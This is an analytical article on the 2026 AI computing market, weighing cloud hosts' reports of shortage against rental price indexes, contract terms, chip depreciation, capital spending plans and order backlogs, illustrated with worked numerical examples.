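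Slow supply can cause a shortage even if demand isn't growing. Suppose customers want 250 units of capacity every year and a host has 100. After doubling its capacity to 200, the host can still accurately report a shortage. Microsoft plans to roughly double its capacity in two years. If customers are still waiting then, flat demand could explain the shortage only if they had wanted more than twice its capacity at the start. The longer a shortage lasts despite rapid construction, the more likely that demand has grown.

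Late deliveries have also contributed. In July Microsoft expected capital spending of over $50 billion in the next quarter, but it spent $45.2 billion. Hood said some suppliers had postponed deliveries of computing capacity, according to 凤凰网.

More efficient software can also end a shortage. Microsoft said it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot assistant since the start of 2026. If Copilot's use had stayed the same, three quarters of the chips serving it would have been freed for other work. A host that is short of chips one year could therefore have too many the next if efficiency improves faster than use grows.

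### Queues and prices

A queue for capacity shows demand only at the current price. That price can be far below the one that would eliminate the queue, because hosts sell much of their capacity under long contracts. A customer that reserved part of Amazon's 2027 capacity may have agreed a price well before using it, and that capacity will count as sold however the market price changes in the meantime.

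Some evidence suggests that buyers have accepted higher prices. In July, Hood cited prices in the spot market, where hosts sell capacity at short notice, as a sign of scarcity. She also said Microsoft's newer contracts reflected the higher cost of components. In October, she said the price of tokens from high-quality models had been higher than expected, according to 凤凰网. Sales at rising prices are better evidence of demand than a queue of customers, but Hood did not say how many customers had refused the new terms.

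A cloud host could measure how much computing customers want at each price by auctioning a small part of its new capacity each month and publishing all the bids. The bids would still reflect only near-term demand.

### Capacity sold, switched on and working

"Capacity" can refer to three different quantities.

| Capacity | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | Computing under contract, including machines that don't exist yet | Amazon's large blocks for 2027 |
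| Switched on | Installed machines with power | Chips that Microsoft has brought into service |
| Working | Machines running a job at a given moment | None of the hosts' statements above gives a figure |

Gigawatts fall between the first two rows, since a site can have power before all its chips arrive.

Cloud hosts can sell far more capacity than they have running. IREN is targeting annualised revenue of more than $4 billion, which it describes as contracted and funded. Its AI cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $200 million, according to EconoTimes. That is $800 million a year, at most a fifth of the target.

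Sceptics' claims that most enterprise GPUs are switched on but idle usually rest on measurements of machines that ordinary companies own or rent. Much of the data comes from firms that sell cluster-management software and observe their own customers. Companies that pay for help with wasted capacity probably have more of it than average. The result also depends on how idleness is defined. Some tools count a chip as busy whenever any program is running on it, while others measure how much of its processing power the program uses.

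Low utilization figures are nevertheless easy to believe. Suppose a bank reserves eight accelerators for an internal assistant that staff use 40 hours a week, and the assistant uses half their capacity on average during those hours. The accelerators then do about 12% of the work they could do in a 168-hour week, even though the host has sold all eight around the clock.

Large AI companies can keep their chips busier because they serve users in many time zones and can switch spare machines to training. But their business traffic is uneven too. In Ramp's data, an average day from Monday to Saturday has about two and a half times as many tokens as a Sunday. If machines served only these customers and had just enough capacity for that average day, they would be about 60% idle on Sundays.

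A host can be sold out while its customers leave rented GPUs idle, so idle enterprise GPUs are consistent with the hosts' statements. But those customers may rent fewer GPUs when their contracts come up for renewal. The bank in the example could move its assistant to a service that bills by the token and give up all eight accelerators. The same work would then need far less hardware, because the service could share its machines among many customers.

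### Hoarding and double ordering

When capacity is scarce, customers have a reason to ask for more than they need. A buyer who needs 100 units might ask three hosts for 100 each, to improve the chance that one delivers in time. The hosts together see demand for 300 units. When the first delivers, the buyer cancels the other two requests, which removes 200 units of demand.

The effect is larger when every buyer does the same. The table shows ten such buyers in a market where the hosts can supply 800 units.

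| | Each buyer asks one host | Each buyer asks three hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Units needed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Units requested | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Units available | 800 | 800 |
| Apparent shortage | 200 | 2,200 |
| Apparent shortage after hosts add 200 units | 0 | 0 |

The real shortage is 200 units in both cases, but duplicate requests make it look eleven times as large. Each host sees only its own requests, so none can easily detect the duplicates. If the hosts built enough capacity for all 3,000 units, two thirds of it would have no customer.

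Hoarding is different because the buyer takes delivery and keeps the spare capacity. A company may leave an idle machine running if it doubts it could get the machine back after releasing it. The trouble engineers reported with Amazon's on-demand machines creates this incentive.

Defenders of the hosts' figures reply that large customers sign binding contracts. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for reserved capacity even if it doesn't use it. If the buyer in the example signed such contracts with all three hosts, it would owe money for 300 units, so it would have a strong reason to sign with only one. If Amazon's large reservations for 2027 work this way, duplicate orders cannot explain much of what Jassy calls sold. They could explain more of the "demand" for 2028 that he mentioned in July.

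Little is public about what customers would owe if they cancelled. But under accounting rules, a US company's reported backlog generally excludes amounts the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty, so capacity in the backlog is more firmly committed than capacity in which a customer has only expressed interest.

Binding contracts leave several risks in place. They don't prevent hoarding, since a customer that has to pay anyway may as well keep the machines. A customer that runs out of money may be unable to pay. Contracts also expire, and those in Microsoft's commercial backlog, which include software subscriptions, had an average remaining length of 2.3 years in July, weighted by value. A host with contracts of that length would need new ones to cover more than half of the five to six years that Jassy expects a chip to last. Microsoft's decision not to renew with Oracle shows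 that even a customer reporting a shortage can leave.

Cloud hosts are customers of the chip makers, and their plans are flexible. In July an analyst asked Hood how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had built too much. She said most of its spending went on processors with fairly short lead times, so it could slow its purchases if demand changed, and that it could also delay construction. This flexibility shifts some of Microsoft's risk to its suppliers. A chip maker's order book is therefore weaker evidence of lasting demand than a binding contract with the final user.

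### Rationing by AI companies

AI companies that run short of computing capacity limit their users, for example by tightening usage limits at busy hours or dropping products that need a lot of computing. Google also limited users when it withdrew its more capable models from free Gemini accounts, though not necessarily because of a shortage.

Usage limits are evidence that chips are in use, because a company with idle machines gains little by turning customers away. Limits on paying customers are stronger evidence than limits on free users, because they put revenue at risk, while a company might restrict free accounts just to sell more subscriptions.

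Limits at busy hours show only that capacity is full at those hours. Suppose a laboratory can handle 100 requests at a time, and users want 120 during eight busy hours and 60 during the other sixteen. It has to turn away requests every day, yet over 24 hours it uses only 73% of its capacity. Shifting work to quiet hours would relieve the shortage without new chips, though the laboratory may already use some of its spare capacity in those hours for training or research.

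Cloud hosts also ration chips between their own products and their customers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* that Microsoft gives chips to Copilot before Azure customers. Azure's shortage therefore depends partly on how Microsoft divides its chips. Copilot also brings in revenue, so giving it priority doesn't necessarily make the chips less profitable.

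Training and research are harder to judge because they earn no revenue directly, and public figures on their share of computing are scarce. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, only about $2 billion of it on running models for users. The share may be quite different now, since OpenAI's revenue has grown enormously. Microsoft named computing for research and development as one cause of its rising operating expenses in 2026, but gave no amount.

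A cloud host can report a shortage even when it has enough machines for all its customers, because it reserves some for its own research. If a host has 100 units, reserves 40 for research and receives customer requests for 75, it will turn away a fifth of those requests. Without the research, it would have 25 units to spare. Google's priority for DeepMind similarly reduces the capacity left for customers, although Google has not published the proportions.

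Laboratories can keep spending on research for many years if the resulting models earn enough to pay for it. But a laboratory that lost its investors' support could cut experiments faster than it could cut service to paying users. The computing capacity it freed would compete with the hosts' new data centres for the same customers.

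## Rental prices for AI chips

Hosts that report shortages seldom say what price customers would pay for more computing. The rental market, where companies hire AI chips by the hour or under longer contracts, shows what customers are willing to pay. A host can't save an unsold hour for later, so it gains by accepting any rent above its running cost. Rents should therefore fall soon after supply catches up with demand, whatever executives say.

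### How the indexes are built

Most rental deals are private, so several companies compile price indexes. Ornn uses the prices of completed rentals. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page lists daily rental indexes for six chips. For the H100 and the older A100, it lists separate versions for hyperscalers (the largest cloud hosts) and neoclouds (specialist hosts such as CoreWeave).

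SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly average of GPU rental prices from cloud hosts, marketplaces and resellers. Each provider contributes one price an hour, and hyperscalers get the most weight. The index excludes implausible jumps and temporarily reuses a provider's last price when new data is missing. For the H100 only, analysts also survey the prices of longer contracts and blend them in gradually.

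The newest indexes come from Platts, the S&P Global business best known for pricing oil and gas. 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, reports that Platts launched 16 daily assessments on 1 December. They cover Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips and its newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300. Each chip has an on-demand price and a price for interruptible service, which the host can cut off at short notice. Platts states both per hour and per million output tokens. The price per token can fall when software improves, even if the hourly rent stays the same.

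Reported rental prices depend on how they are measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two unnamed measures for mid-October. Completed H100 rentals at neoclouds averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers was $3.53, or 29% higher. The first measure gives more weight to large rentals, and the second counts each listing once.

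A gap that large can arise even if nobody gets a discount. Suppose one host rents out 8,000 chip-hours at $2.50 each, and two small hosts rent out 1,000 each at $3.50 and $4.00. The average weighted by volume is $2.75, but the median listing is $3.50. Some listings are also for machines that nobody has rented at the advertised price, so advertised prices are weaker evidence of demand than prices actually paid.

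Contract length can matter even more, as SemiAnalysis' H100 figures show.

| | Composite index | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| December 2025 | $2.81 | $1.45–2.00 |
| February 2026 | $2.83 | $1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

The midpoint for one-year contracts rose 38% in five months, while the composite index barely moved. A likely reason is the weight the index gives to hyperscalers' prices. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle kept their rates largely unchanged in 2025 while smaller hosts cut theirs. An index that depends heavily on prices that change so little could fail to reflect either a shortage or a glut.

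### The rise in rents during 2026

On-demand H100s had sold out by February 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. An index of on-demand prices has little to measure when there is hardly anything to rent. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in April, SemiAnalysis reported that its analysts had looked for 64 H100s or H200s and that half the providers they asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

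Blackwell rents rose much faster than H100 rents. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) put the Blackwell rent at $4.08 in April, up 48% in 60 days. The figures below for May to 23 November come from Ornn's index, as reported in *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (TechNews 科技新報, 2026) and *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a news post on a Chinese investors' forum. The last figure comes from EconoTimes. Figures marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes.

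| 2026 | B200 rent per hour |
|---|---|
| Mid-February | about $2.76 |
| Mid-April | $4.08 |
| 30 May | $6.11 |
| Late August | about $6.13 |
| 8 November | about $9.95 |
| 23 November | $9.07 |
| 28 November | $9.52 |

Ornn's data showed that by October, every chip model it tracked rented for more than in January, including the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. If customers had wanted only the newest chips, the A100's rent would probably have fallen. The increase suggests that computing in general was scarce, which supports what the hosts said about shortages.

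### Signs of oversupply in late November

The first reports of a possible glut came a few weeks later. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Around the same time, SemiAnalysis sent its institutional clients a note about SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also rents out AI data centres. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) and stories in many other outlets all took their information from that one note.

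According to SpaceX资讯, the note contained two pieces of news:

- SpaceX had cut its rents for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, about what it charged large customers such as Anthropic and Google.
- Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering them to other customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the price in Ornn's index.

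Yet EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that rents were rising again that week for three of the four chips it covered. The next table shows its figures beside Ornn's. EconoTimes does not name its benchmark, but the two sets of prices are close enough for a rough comparison.

| Chip | Peak (Ornn) | 23 November (Ornn) | 28 November (EconoTimes) | Change from peak |
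|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | about $9.95, 8 November | $9.07 | $9.52 | −4% |
| H200 | about $7.77, 11 November | $6.53 | $6.88 | −11% |
| B300 | about $14.30, mid-October | $10.87 | $10.85 | −24% |

Reports of rising and falling rents seem to conflict mostly because they cover different periods. Rents for the B200 and H200 fell from their peaks in early November and then recovered part of the loss. Chip type also matters, since B300 rents kept falling. EconoTimes suggests that buyers may expect B300 supply to improve.

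Even after SpaceX's price cut, its rent of $10–12 was above Ornn's index figure for the B200 and close to that for the B300. Small customers had been paying extra to get chips quickly, and that premium disappeared. This is evidence that the shortage was easing, but not that Blackwell chips had become hard to rent out. SemiAnalysis did not think the market had peaked and still expected new Blackwell projects to earn good returns.

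Musk replied on 28 November that deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters, which companies use for training, cost more. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that he also said SpaceX's average rent per chip was rising. An average can rise even if every rent falls, provided that expensive chips become a large enough share of the fleet. For example, if half of a host's chips are H200s at $5 and half are Blackwells at $12, the average is $8.50. If the rents drop to $4.50 and $11 but Blackwells grow to 80% of the fleet, the average rises to $9.70.

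Anthropic may have returned the H200s because it needed less computing, preferred newer chips, or found the site inconvenient. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites and had rented it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. It is unclear from the reports on the returned chips whether they are at that site. The rent SpaceX gets for the chips next will be better evidence of demand than their return. If it finds customers at $5 per chip per hour, the 50,000 chips will still bring in about $2.2 billion a year.

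US policy may have added to the supply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points to restrictions on Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which could free capacity for American laboratories. If rents fell for that reason, the drop would be weak evidence about whether existing American customers still want computing.

In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that brokers had seen some AI start-ups quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented. Renters had also been subletting in April, when SemiAnalysis treated it as a sign of shortage. A start-up can profit by subletting while rents are rising, but one that sublets while they are falling has probably reserved too much. The December report therefore fits the hoarding that a shortage encourages, though it gives no indication of how many servers are involved.

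### What contract prices imply about later years

Unlike rents for immediate use, long contracts provide evidence about demand in 2029 and 2030. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the revenue per megawatt of AI computing under contracts of different lengths. The figures come from company disclosures, except those in the second row, which the bank HSBC estimated.

| Customer's commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year |
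|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months (CoreWeave) | about $40 million |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period (SpaceX with Anthropic and Google) | $22–50 million |
| 3 years (IREN's recent contracts) | over $20 million |
| 5 years (Nvidia's contract with IREN) | $18.2–18.7 million |
| 5 years (Nscale's average) | $13.5 million |
| 5 years (Microsoft's contract with IREN) | $9.7 million |

Customers pay two to four times as much per year for a few months as for five years, which suggests that the market expects scarcity to ease. If a five-year contract and a series of short rentals had the same expected value, and the short-term price lasted for one year, then

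implied price in years 2–5 = (5 × five-year price − short-term price) ÷ 4

If a five-year contract costs $18.5 million a year and its first year is worth the short-term price of $40 million, the remaining four years are worth an average of $13.1 million each, a fall of two thirds. The expected fall is probably smaller, because hosts also accept lower prices in return for certainty and large orders. Some of the cheaper contracts may also have been signed before prices rose in 2026.

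Even so, the implied price is above the cost of construction, which Cape Fear Advisors put at $8.6–11.4 million per megawatt per year when spread over five years. The owner also has to pay for power, staff and interest. At the higher contract prices, hosts could recover their costs even if rents fell sharply, provided the customers keep paying. These contracts are better evidence of durable demand than the rents of November 2026. But Nvidia's contract deserves less weight, because Nvidia sells the chips that IREN uses and so gains from IREN's expansion.

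Silicon Data publishes a forward curve, an estimate of the on-demand rents that the market expects at future dates. In spring 2026, some buyers feared that the market would tighten. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand rental, because some companies would pay more than the current rent to secure future supply. By October, the short-term price was far above the long-term one, so customers were now paying extra for immediate supply. SpaceX's offer of H200s for early 2027 at 23% below the November index fits this later pattern.

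EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) reports that the B200 also has one-year and two-year price series. A fall in the one-year price while the two-year price held steady would suggest a temporary glut.

Market forecasts have also been badly wrong. In June, traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that the B200's rent would return to its May record of $6.11. Five months later, the rent was over 60% above that record.

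### Why rents can be high without durable demand

Only a small part of the world's AI computing is available at short notice, so small changes in supply can move short-term rents a great deal. Suppose long contracts cover 950 of a market's 1,000 chips at $3 an hour, and the other 50 rent for $9 because 60 customers want one. If 15 more chips become available, hosts compete for customers and the short-term rent might drop 56%, to $4. The average rent on the original 1,000 chips would then fall only 8%, from $3.30 to $3.05. Short-term rents are therefore an early sign of a change in the market but a poor measure of what most hosts earn.

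Rents also don't show where the customer's money came from. Phillips (2026) observes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell, and concludes that the industry's costs increasingly exceed what it can charge. According to SpaceX资讯, the B200's rent rose 48% between late August and late November, while the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million. A company that rents B200s and sells tokens at these prices would need to sell 2.9 times as many tokens per chip-hour to keep rent at the same share of revenue.

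The shift to cheaper models may have made that possible for some companies, because smaller models need less chip time per token. Large laboratories also rent most of their chips under longer contracts, so their costs rise more slowly than the index. The comparison shows that companies renting at short notice are under pressure, but not that the whole industry sells below cost. Some short-notice renters may be covering their losses with investors' money.

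Expensive memory is another possible cause of high rents. According to 张's *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said in July that memory prices had risen fourfold. *The Architecture of the Future*, by temple8capital, argues that a B200 bought for $40,000 in late 2025 would cost more to replace a year later. If new chips cost more, hosts buy fewer of them and can charge more for those they already own.

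*The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays about 7% interest on most of its debt because contracts with creditworthy customers back it. Investors wanted 15% to 16% to hold its ordinary bonds. Investors trust the signed contracts much more than CoreWeave's ability to find the next customers, although bondholders also charge more because secured lenders have first claim on the assets.

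The yearly payment on a loan of *P* at interest rate *i* over *n* years is

payment = *P* × *i* ÷ (1 − (1 + *i*)^(−*n*))

For the hypothetical $50,000 accelerator from the first section, including its running cost of $0.50 an hour, the required rent is:

| Case | Required hourly rent |
|---|---|
| No interest | $1.64 |
| 7% interest | $1.89 |
| 15% interest | $2.20 |
| 15% interest, and the chip costs 20% more | $2.54 |

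The figure in the last row is 65 cents higher than the one in the second row. The B200's rent rose by almost $4 between late August and its November peak, so higher costs can directly explain only a small part of the increase. They could have a larger effect if they stopped many projects.

Lenders' stricter terms could also raise rents without any growth in the use of AI, by pushing start-ups from buying chips to renting them, but only if hosts can't pay for the extra chips either. Otherwise, hosts can buy the chips that start-ups don't and rent them out.

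Some evidence suggests that specialist AI hosts are struggling to raise money. SpaceX资讯 reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise's lending arm refuses credit to young specialist hosts, and that CoreWeave's bonds have reached record lows. Many specialist hosts borrow against their chips, so lower rental prices also reduce how much they can borrow. *ChronoScale's $7.5B Odessa deal* (Sean, 2026) describes a Texas project in which the host had secured power and an AI laboratory as the customer but had not completed the financing for the chips.

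These examples concern hosts, so they show that credit limited supply, not that it turned buyers into renters. Rents also fell in November while credit was tightening, which does not support the argument. Records of start-ups that rented chips after a lender refused them a loan would test the argument directly.

### How long a chip keeps earning

Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life, which is called depreciation, rather than deducting it all from profits when they buy the chip. Jassy's estimate of five to six years is disputed, and the number of years a company chooses greatly affects its reported profits. The next table shows a year's profit on the hypothetical accelerator when it rents around the clock for $2.20 an hour, which leaves $14,892 after running costs and before depreciation.

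| Assumed life | Yearly depreciation | Reported yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $16,667 | −$1,775 |
| 5 years | $10,000 | $4,892 |
| 6 years | $8,333 | $6,559 |

The cash is the same in each row. If the chip stops earning after four years, a company that assumed six will have overstated its profits and will have to write off the remaining third of the purchase price.

Those who think the assumed lives are too long point to how fast Nvidia improves its chips. Nvidia introduces a new design about every two years, and temple8capital estimates that the B200 produces 12,305 tokens a second, against about 3,000 for the H100. At the rents of 28 November, a million tokens cost about 21 cents on a B200 and 27 cents on an H100, which rented for $2.95 an hour. If each new generation produced four times as many tokens for the same rent, and customers cared only about the cost per token, a chip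 that first rented for $9.52 an hour would earn $2.38 after two years and about $0.60 after four, barely above the running cost in the example. Creditors also worry about obsolescence. *Mind The GAAP* (2025) quotes a report that lists it among the risks facing Oracle.

Supporters of a five- or six-year useful life can argue that customers still rent older chips. The A100 was six years old in 2026, and its rental price was rising. The midpoint price of a one-year H100 contract fell only about a fifth between late 2023 and March 2026, from $2.98 to $2.35. Older chips can also run smaller models and do other work that doesn't need the newest hardware.

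The same SemiAnalysis data can support the critics, because the composite H100 index fell 58% over that period, from $6.62 to $2.80. The index started unusually high, when customers were paying far more for immediate access than for a one-year contract. The contract price is closer to what a host could rely on, so it better indicates how much the chip can earn.

The A100's record shows that a chip can work and find customers for six years. But the sixth year came during a shortage, when customers had few alternatives. The rental price of five-year-old H100s in 2028 would be a better test if new chips were easy to get by then.

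## Capital spending plans and order backlogs

A host that orders chips in December 2026 is betting on rents that nobody will observe until 2028 or later. The largest buyers have sharply increased these bets. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion on capital equipment in 2026, according to company figures collected in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That is up to about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025, as reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

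| Company | Earlier plan for 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $180–190 billion (April) | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | – | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion (July) | up to $145 billion |

SpaceX plans to spend up to $88 billion more. Companies have given less guidance for 2027. Alphabet told investors in April that its spending would rise again in 2027 (MarketBeat, 2026). *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives a figure of $300 billion, but it is unclear whether that number came from the company, since its finance chief promised details with the fourth-quarter results. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that several banks, including Evercore and Bank of America, expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

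### Why a budget might be evidence

The managers who set these budgets know things outsiders don't, such as which customers are renewing, how busy the machines are and what price the last buyer accepted. They risk little by talking up demand, but a great deal by spending $200 billion to meet it. A large budget is therefore a costly signal, and more believable than an executive's optimism.

The companies have also mostly planned too little so far, which counts in their favour. Alphabet raised its 2025 plan three times, to $91–93 billion, according to Invezz. *Big Tech's $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden's economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026) put the four companies' plans for 2026 at about $630 billion in February. Outside forecasters did worse than the companies. According to a Wells Fargo note quoted by Fortune (2026) in January, the analysts' consensus was 34% growth for the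 year, and the previous year's consensus had been 50 percentage points too low.

Repeated upward revisions to capital spending plans suggest that the companies kept finding more reasons to buy than they had expected, but customers' willingness to pay is only one of several possible reasons.

### What else a bigger budget can mean

Capital spending can rise because parts become more expensive. Amazon attributed the $20 billion increase in its spending plan to memory prices. If memory had made up a tenth of the original plan, a doubling of its price would explain the whole increase, and Amazon would get no more capacity than it had originally planned. In a normal year, spending growth understates growth in the amount of new computing bought. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 80% more spending would buy about 2.3 times as much new computing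 as the year before.

Another is fear of falling behind. Invezz describes executives who risk their profits if they keep building and AI adoption lags, but who see pulling back as certain defeat. Wells Fargo's analysts called it an arms race. A simple model shows how much this weakens the signal. Let *p* be the probability, in a company's own judgement, that demand will last. If the company builds, it gains *G* when demand lasts and loses *L* when it doesn't. If it stays out and demand lasts, rivals take its customers and it loses *F*. Building is the better choice when

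*p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L* + *F*)

Suppose that a company would gain $50 billion (*G*) from building if demand lasts and lose $100 billion (*L*) if it doesn't. If the company has nothing to fear from rivals (*F* = 0), it builds only if it thinks the chance of lasting demand is above 67%. If staying out when demand lasts could cost it $150 billion (*F*), perhaps because its search or software business would suffer, it builds at anything above 33%. Outsiders see the same construction in both cases, but in the second they can infer only that the company thinks the chance of lasting demand is above 33%.

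Capital spending driven by fear of missing demand is still some evidence of that demand, because a company that was sure demand would collapse would have no such fear. But a budget set out of fear can be rational for the company yet a poor forecast of whether the average data centre will be profitable.

Some of the capacity also never reaches the rental market. According to Epoch AI, Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. The rest goes to its AI laboratory and to internal systems such as content recommendation. Google DeepMind has first claim on computing, and Search and YouTube compete with Cloud for what remains, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Meta accounts for about a fifth of the four companies' planned spending and mainly builds for itself. Outside estimates suggest that about half of its AI chips were used to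 select posts and advertisements in mid-2025.

Better advertising may be one of the most durable uses of AI, since Meta pays for it from existing profits. But a specialist host can infer little from this about whether companies will rent its chips, except where Meta itself becomes a customer.

The largest difficulty with using capital budgets as evidence of demand is that they are based on forecasts. A chip maker that cites the hosts' spending plans as proof of real demand is citing its customers' opinion about future demand. The hosts form that opinion partly from token volumes and queues for capacity, which are already public, so an observer who counts both the shortage and the budgets as evidence may be counting the shortage twice.

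Suppose a host would raise its budget 95% of the time when customers are queuing, whether or not their demand will last. For an observer who already knows about the queue, the higher budget is then no further evidence of lasting demand. A higher budget is further evidence only to the extent that it reflects something the host alone knows, such as that customers are asking for ten-year terms. Hosts could make their spending plans much better evidence by publishing the price and utilisation forecasts behind them.

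### Alphabet's third quarter

Alphabet's accounts show how this bet affects a very profitable company. The figures below come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), except cloud revenue, which comes from Gerut.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud revenue | $30.7 billion | +103% |
| Operating income, whole company | $40.6 billion | +30% |
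| Depreciation | $8.4 billion | +49% |
| Operating cash flow | $42.3 billion | −13% |
| Capital expenditure | $51.4 billion | +114% |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion | from +$24.5 billion |

Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash its business generates minus what it spends on long-lived assets, has been negative for two quarters in a row. In the latest quarter, capital spending equalled 121% of operating cash flow, so Alphabet had to find the remaining $9.1 billion elsewhere. It needs to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year.

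Timing explains part of the shortfall. Changes in working capital, such as unpaid customer bills, tax payments and inventory, used up $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. But some of that money is AI investment. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. The company gave no reason, but its new sales of TPU systems may explain part of the increase.

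Cloud revenue is the strongest evidence for demand in these accounts. Google's cloud revenue was about $15.6 billion higher than in the same quarter a year earlier, and Gerut reports that the cloud business's operating margin widened to 36.2%. That is an operating profit of about $11 billion.

The margin makes the investment look better than it is, though, because costs include depreciation only on equipment already in service, and Alphabet bought most of that equipment when its budgets were much smaller. Its capital spending in the quarter was six times its depreciation. If spending stayed at $51.4 billion a quarter for many years, depreciation would eventually rise to the same amount, whatever useful life Alphabet chose. That would add $43 billion to quarterly costs, more than Alphabet's total operating income in the third quarter. Alphabet can absorb this if the new equipment earns enough,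 and the 103% growth is a reason to think it could, but the accounts do not yet include any profit from the equipment ordered in 2026.

The accounts also suggest that hosts are risking other people's money as well as their own. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares during the quarter and bought back no shares. In June it had announced an equity raise of $84.8 billion, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, with Microsoft the exception.

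New investors' willingness to pay is also some evidence of demand, because they have their own reasons to examine it closely. But investors were divided. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11% after the results, although slower growth in Search contributed. The analyst Luke Lango defended the company, telling clients that it had a problem financing the expansion, "not a 'nobody wants it' problem". The growth in cloud revenue supports Lango on current demand, but it doesn't show whether customers will pay enough over the life of the equipment.

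### From contract to revenue

Hosts answer this doubt by pointing to their order books. Backlog is contracted revenue for services the host has not yet delivered. *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026) distinguishes backlog, a company's own total of future revenue under committed contracts, from remaining performance obligations (RPO), which follow accounting rules. The two can be almost the same. CoreWeave reported $132.5 billion in backlog and $132.3 billion in RPO at the end of September 2026.

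Customers have paid little of this money so far. For example, a customer might sign a contract for $50 billion of computing, delivered in equal yearly amounts over five years, and pay $2 billion in advance.

| | At signing | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue reported so far | 0 | $10 billion |
| Backlog | $50 billion | $40 billion |
| Deferred revenue, part of the backlog | $2 billion | 0 |

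Deferred revenue is what the host has billed or collected before doing the work. A cloud commitment is a promise of later spending that the host has not yet invoiced (Sean, 2026, *Cloud Commitment vs Deferred Revenue*). CoreWeave's deferred revenue was $10.0 billion, so customers had paid or been billed for less than 8% of its remaining obligations.

An order backlog is better evidence of demand than a spending plan because it consists of contracts that customers have signed, usually at an agreed price and for several years, and that the host can enforce. Its value as evidence depends on who those customers are.

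Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet's backlog was $567.7 billion at the end of September. The backlog includes TPU systems that Google will sell outright, and MarketBeat reports that Google expects most of the revenue from those sales in 2027. Google has to keep finding customers for systems it rents out, but a sale brings in money once and passes the risk that demand won't last to the buyer.

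### Two customers

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the contracts that AI companies and others have signed for computing. OpenAI accounts for $730.4 billion and Anthropic for $671.5 billion, followed by Microsoft at $70.9 billion and Meta at $65.2 billion. The total counts contracts at face value and includes deals that only set an upper limit, so it overstates what the buyers must pay.

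The next table shows the two laboratories' contracts with the largest hosts. The figures for Anthropic's deals with Google and Microsoft are the minimum amounts in its IPO filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Host | Contracts with the two laboratories |
|---|---|
| Oracle | about $300 billion, all from OpenAI |
| Microsoft | about $295 billion: $250 billion from OpenAI, at least $44.9 billion from Anthropic |
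| Amazon | $248 billion |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion from Anthropic |

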